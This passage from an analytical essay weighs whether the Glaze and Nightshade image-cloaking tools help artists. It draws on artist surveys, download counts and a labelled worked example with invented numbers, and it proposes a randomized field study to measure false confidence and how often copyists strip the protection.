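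The comparison with virus scanners fails for pictures that are already published. A scanner runs on its owner's computer, so one update improves the protection of every file there and may even remove a virus that got in earlier. An artist's published pictures are on other people's computers, where the artist can't update them. They are like encrypted messages that an eavesdropper can record and keep until someone finds a way to read them. Treating the pictures again only helps against people who don't yet have a copy and don't find an old one. It would also take about 24 hours for 200 pictures, at the 7.3 minutes per picture that Shan and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor.

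Users of a spam filter see the junk that gets through, so they know roughly how well the filter works. An artist usually doesn't see when a perturbation fails, because the copyist trains the model somewhere else.

Glaze isn't worse than nothing just because old pictures can't be fixed. If someone breaks the protection on pictures an artist would have posted anyway, the artist is roughly where they would have been without it, apart from the effort and the slight loss of quality. The artist is much worse off only if they posted something they would have kept offline without Glaze. The disagreement is therefore largely about how Glaze affects what artists choose to post.

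### What artists say

Many artists were ready to withdraw their work before Glaze existed. Over 95% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey posted work online, and 53% of those expected to reduce or remove it, if they hadn't already. Of these, more than half thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

Glaze is meant to let these artists keep posting, so what the critics call extra exposure is partly intended. Good enough protection lets the artists keep their main way of finding customers, but if it is too weak, copyists get pictures that the artists would otherwise have taken down.

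Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists about AI companies' crawlers. This group is different from the one that forged ownership claims, and two of its members also made Glaze. Of the artists surveyed, 83% had done something in response to AI-generated art, and 71% of those used Glaze, or about six in ten of the whole sample. Posting less work and using lower resolution were also common. The researchers recruited through professional artists' own networks, so Glaze is probably less common among artists in general.

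The same survey gives some support to the Glaze team's view that artists understand imperfect protection. Among artists who had not heard of robots.txt before, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Yet 47% of all the artists already used it or were interested in doing so. Many artists are evidently willing to use a measure they expect to fail some of the time. But these answers are about trust in AI companies, and someone who expects a company to ignore robots.txt may still believe that a perturbation will stop it.

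Whether Glaze's users are overconfident depends partly on where they heard about it. Shan and colleagues say they repeatedly warned users, on the website and by email, that Glaze is not a permanent solution. But Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), published the year after the bypass study, told readers that "Glaze ensures the output looks completely different from the artist's style". An artist who learned about Glaze from that article could easily trust it too much.

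Most artists seem to find the loss of quality acceptable. Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and treated pictures, and more than 92% were willing to post the treated version at the strength used in the main tests. Nearly a third would accept a perturbation four times as strong, which is plainly visible. Over 80% said they already used watermarks or lower resolution, which spoil a picture more. But the pairs were chosen at random, and artists may be less tolerant of changes to their own work. According to Chicago magazine, early users also got malware warnings when they downloaded Glaze, because someone had anonymously added it to a list of reported viruses soon after its release.

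Glaze can reduce only the harm that comes from style copying. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Generative AI had reduced the income of 54% and the job security or client base of 75%. Some said they had lost their jobs or that managers had pushed them to use AI. Glaze can't stop an employer from replacing an illustrator with a generator that imitates no particular artist. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that artists with strong negative views were more likely to take part, so the survey probably overstates the damage.

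They also note that researchers have hardly studied how artists use Glaze and Nightshade. The most important missing figure is how much users would post without the tools.

### Downloads and deployment

People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release. By March 2025, Glaze had over 5 million downloads and Nightshade had over 2 million, according to Chicago magazine. *Light in the darkness*, TU Darmstadt's June 2025 announcement of the LightShed attack, reports more than 8.8 million downloads for the two combined.

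These figures show that many people want protection, but not how many artists have it, since a download may be an update, a copy for a second computer or a trial that ended after one picture. They also don't show whether any attempt at copying failed.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce for similar tools too. Of the 34 generative safeguards that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, only three had outside evidence beyond studies of human viewers, and none had evidence of sustained operation. DORMANT, which protects photos of people from being turned into videos, was tested on six commercial animation services. IDProtector, which is meant to stop generators from making new pictures of a person from reference photos, was also tested on commercial services. The third, AIR, protects against face swapping, but its developers used Amazon's face recognition service only to score the results,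 not as the system they were trying to stop. The count excludes Glaze and Nightshade because Zhang and colleagues class them as unlearnable examples.

There is little sign that the tools have changed what AI companies do. Chicago magazine's long profile of the laboratory mentions entertainment companies that asked it for help, but no AI company that stopped scraping or bought a licence because of Glaze or Nightshade. TU Darmstadt reports that OpenAI said it would block some prompts for the styles of living artists, after ChatGPT users flooded social media with imitations of Studio Ghibli's films. The university doesn't connect that decision with either tool.

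AI companies have bought licences from large publishers. Liu and colleagues found 484 popular websites that removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024, and many belonged to publishers with announced licensing deals. Nothing in their findings suggests that poisoned pictures helped bring about these deals. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Nightshade, which is meant as a deterrent.

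Among individual copyists, several groups tried to get around Glaze within three months of its release. One used a method that imitates a style from a single picture, and another repeatedly smoothed the pixels. Shan and colleagues found that Glaze withstood both. These attempts show that some people made an effort, but not what share of copyists did, or how many others gave up when an imitation came out badly.

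### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the disagreement depends on a few unknown quantities. Suppose that copying would cost an artist H dollars a year without protection, and that a share s of this harm comes from copyists who make no effort to remove a perturbation. The tool prevents a fraction e of the harm from these careless copyists and none of the rest. Using it costs c dollars a year in time and lost quality. Because of the tool, the artist also posts more pictures, an increase of x over what they would otherwise have posted, and the harm grows in proportion. The yearly gain from using the tool is then

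gain = s·e·H − x·(1 − s·e)·H − c

The first term is the harm avoided on pictures the artist would have posted anyway. The second is the harm from the additional pictures, which the tool also partly protects.

All the values in the table are invented, as are e = 50% and c = $100, which stay the same throughout.

| Case | Harm without the tool (H) | Careless share (s) | Extra pictures (x) | Yearly gain |
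|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1,000 | 60% | 10% | +$130 |
| More false confidence | $1,000 | 60% | 40% | −$80 |
| Fewer careless copyists | $1,000 | 30% | 10% | −$35 |
| Less copying to begin with | $300 | 60% | 10% | −$31 |

If only one starting value changes, the answer reverses when the artist posts over 29% more pictures, when the careless share falls below 36%, or when the harm without the tool is less than about $435. If the artist posts no extra pictures, the other starting values give a gain of $200.

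The careless share is likely to fall over time, because once someone works out a bypass, others can run it without understanding it. If the share were 60% for two years and 20% for the next three, the average would be 36% and the artist would roughly break even over the five years. The critics' point about old pictures matters here because an update may raise the careless share again for new work, but not for pictures that copyists already have.

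The formula understates the tool's benefit in one respect, because it counts the extra pictures only as a loss, although artists post pictures to find customers. With the starting values, the tool prevents 30% of all copying harm, so a picture that would lead to $10 of harm without it leads to $7 with it. If that picture brings in $8 of work, it is worth posting only with the tool. False confidence does damage by leading artists to post pictures that bring in less than the harm they lead to. For example, an artist who believed that the tool prevented 90% of the harm would post the same picture even if it brought in only $4, and would lose $3.

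A copyist needs only about 20 works to imitate a style, so harm may not grow in proportion to the number of unprotected pictures online. An artist who already has 200 there probably risks little by posting 60 more. A newcomer who has kept everything offline risks much more by posting a first portfolio, and has the most to lose from trusting the tool too much.

### A field study

Simply comparing artists who use Glaze with artists who don't would be misleading, because Glaze users are probably more worried about AI and also take other precautions. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) similarly warns that linking artists' choices to the release of particular tools requires thorough statistical analysis.

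A better study would recruit artists who don't yet use the tool and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would receive the tool with its usual description, the second would also receive measured failure rates for different kinds of art, and the third would wait a year for the tool. Researchers would record how much each artist posted, what commissions they received, and how much time they spent on protection. The difference in posting between artists with the tool and those still waiting would give x. If artists who had seen the failure rates posted less than those given only the usual description, the gap would suggest how much of x came from false confidence.

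To estimate s, the researchers could hire hobbyists who already train generators on particular styles. They would give each hobbyist a consenting artist's portfolio and pay for a good imitation, without saying whether the pictures were protected. They would record who cleaned the pictures and how much extra time, data and computing it took, which is close to the measure that Zhang and colleagues propose for unlearnable examples. Potential buyers of such art would then judge the imitations. Payment may make the hobbyists try harder than ordinary copyists, so the study would probably underestimate the careless share.

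Measuring the actual harm would be harder. Researchers could watch sites such as Civitai, where people share generators trained on particular artists, but few artists in a study would be copied in any one year. If 2% of unprotected artists were copied each year and the tool halved that (both figures are again invented), a study would need about 2,300 artists in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to check whether copyists who gave up on protected pictures had moved on to artists in the waiting group, which would make the tool look effective even if the total amount of copying had not changed.
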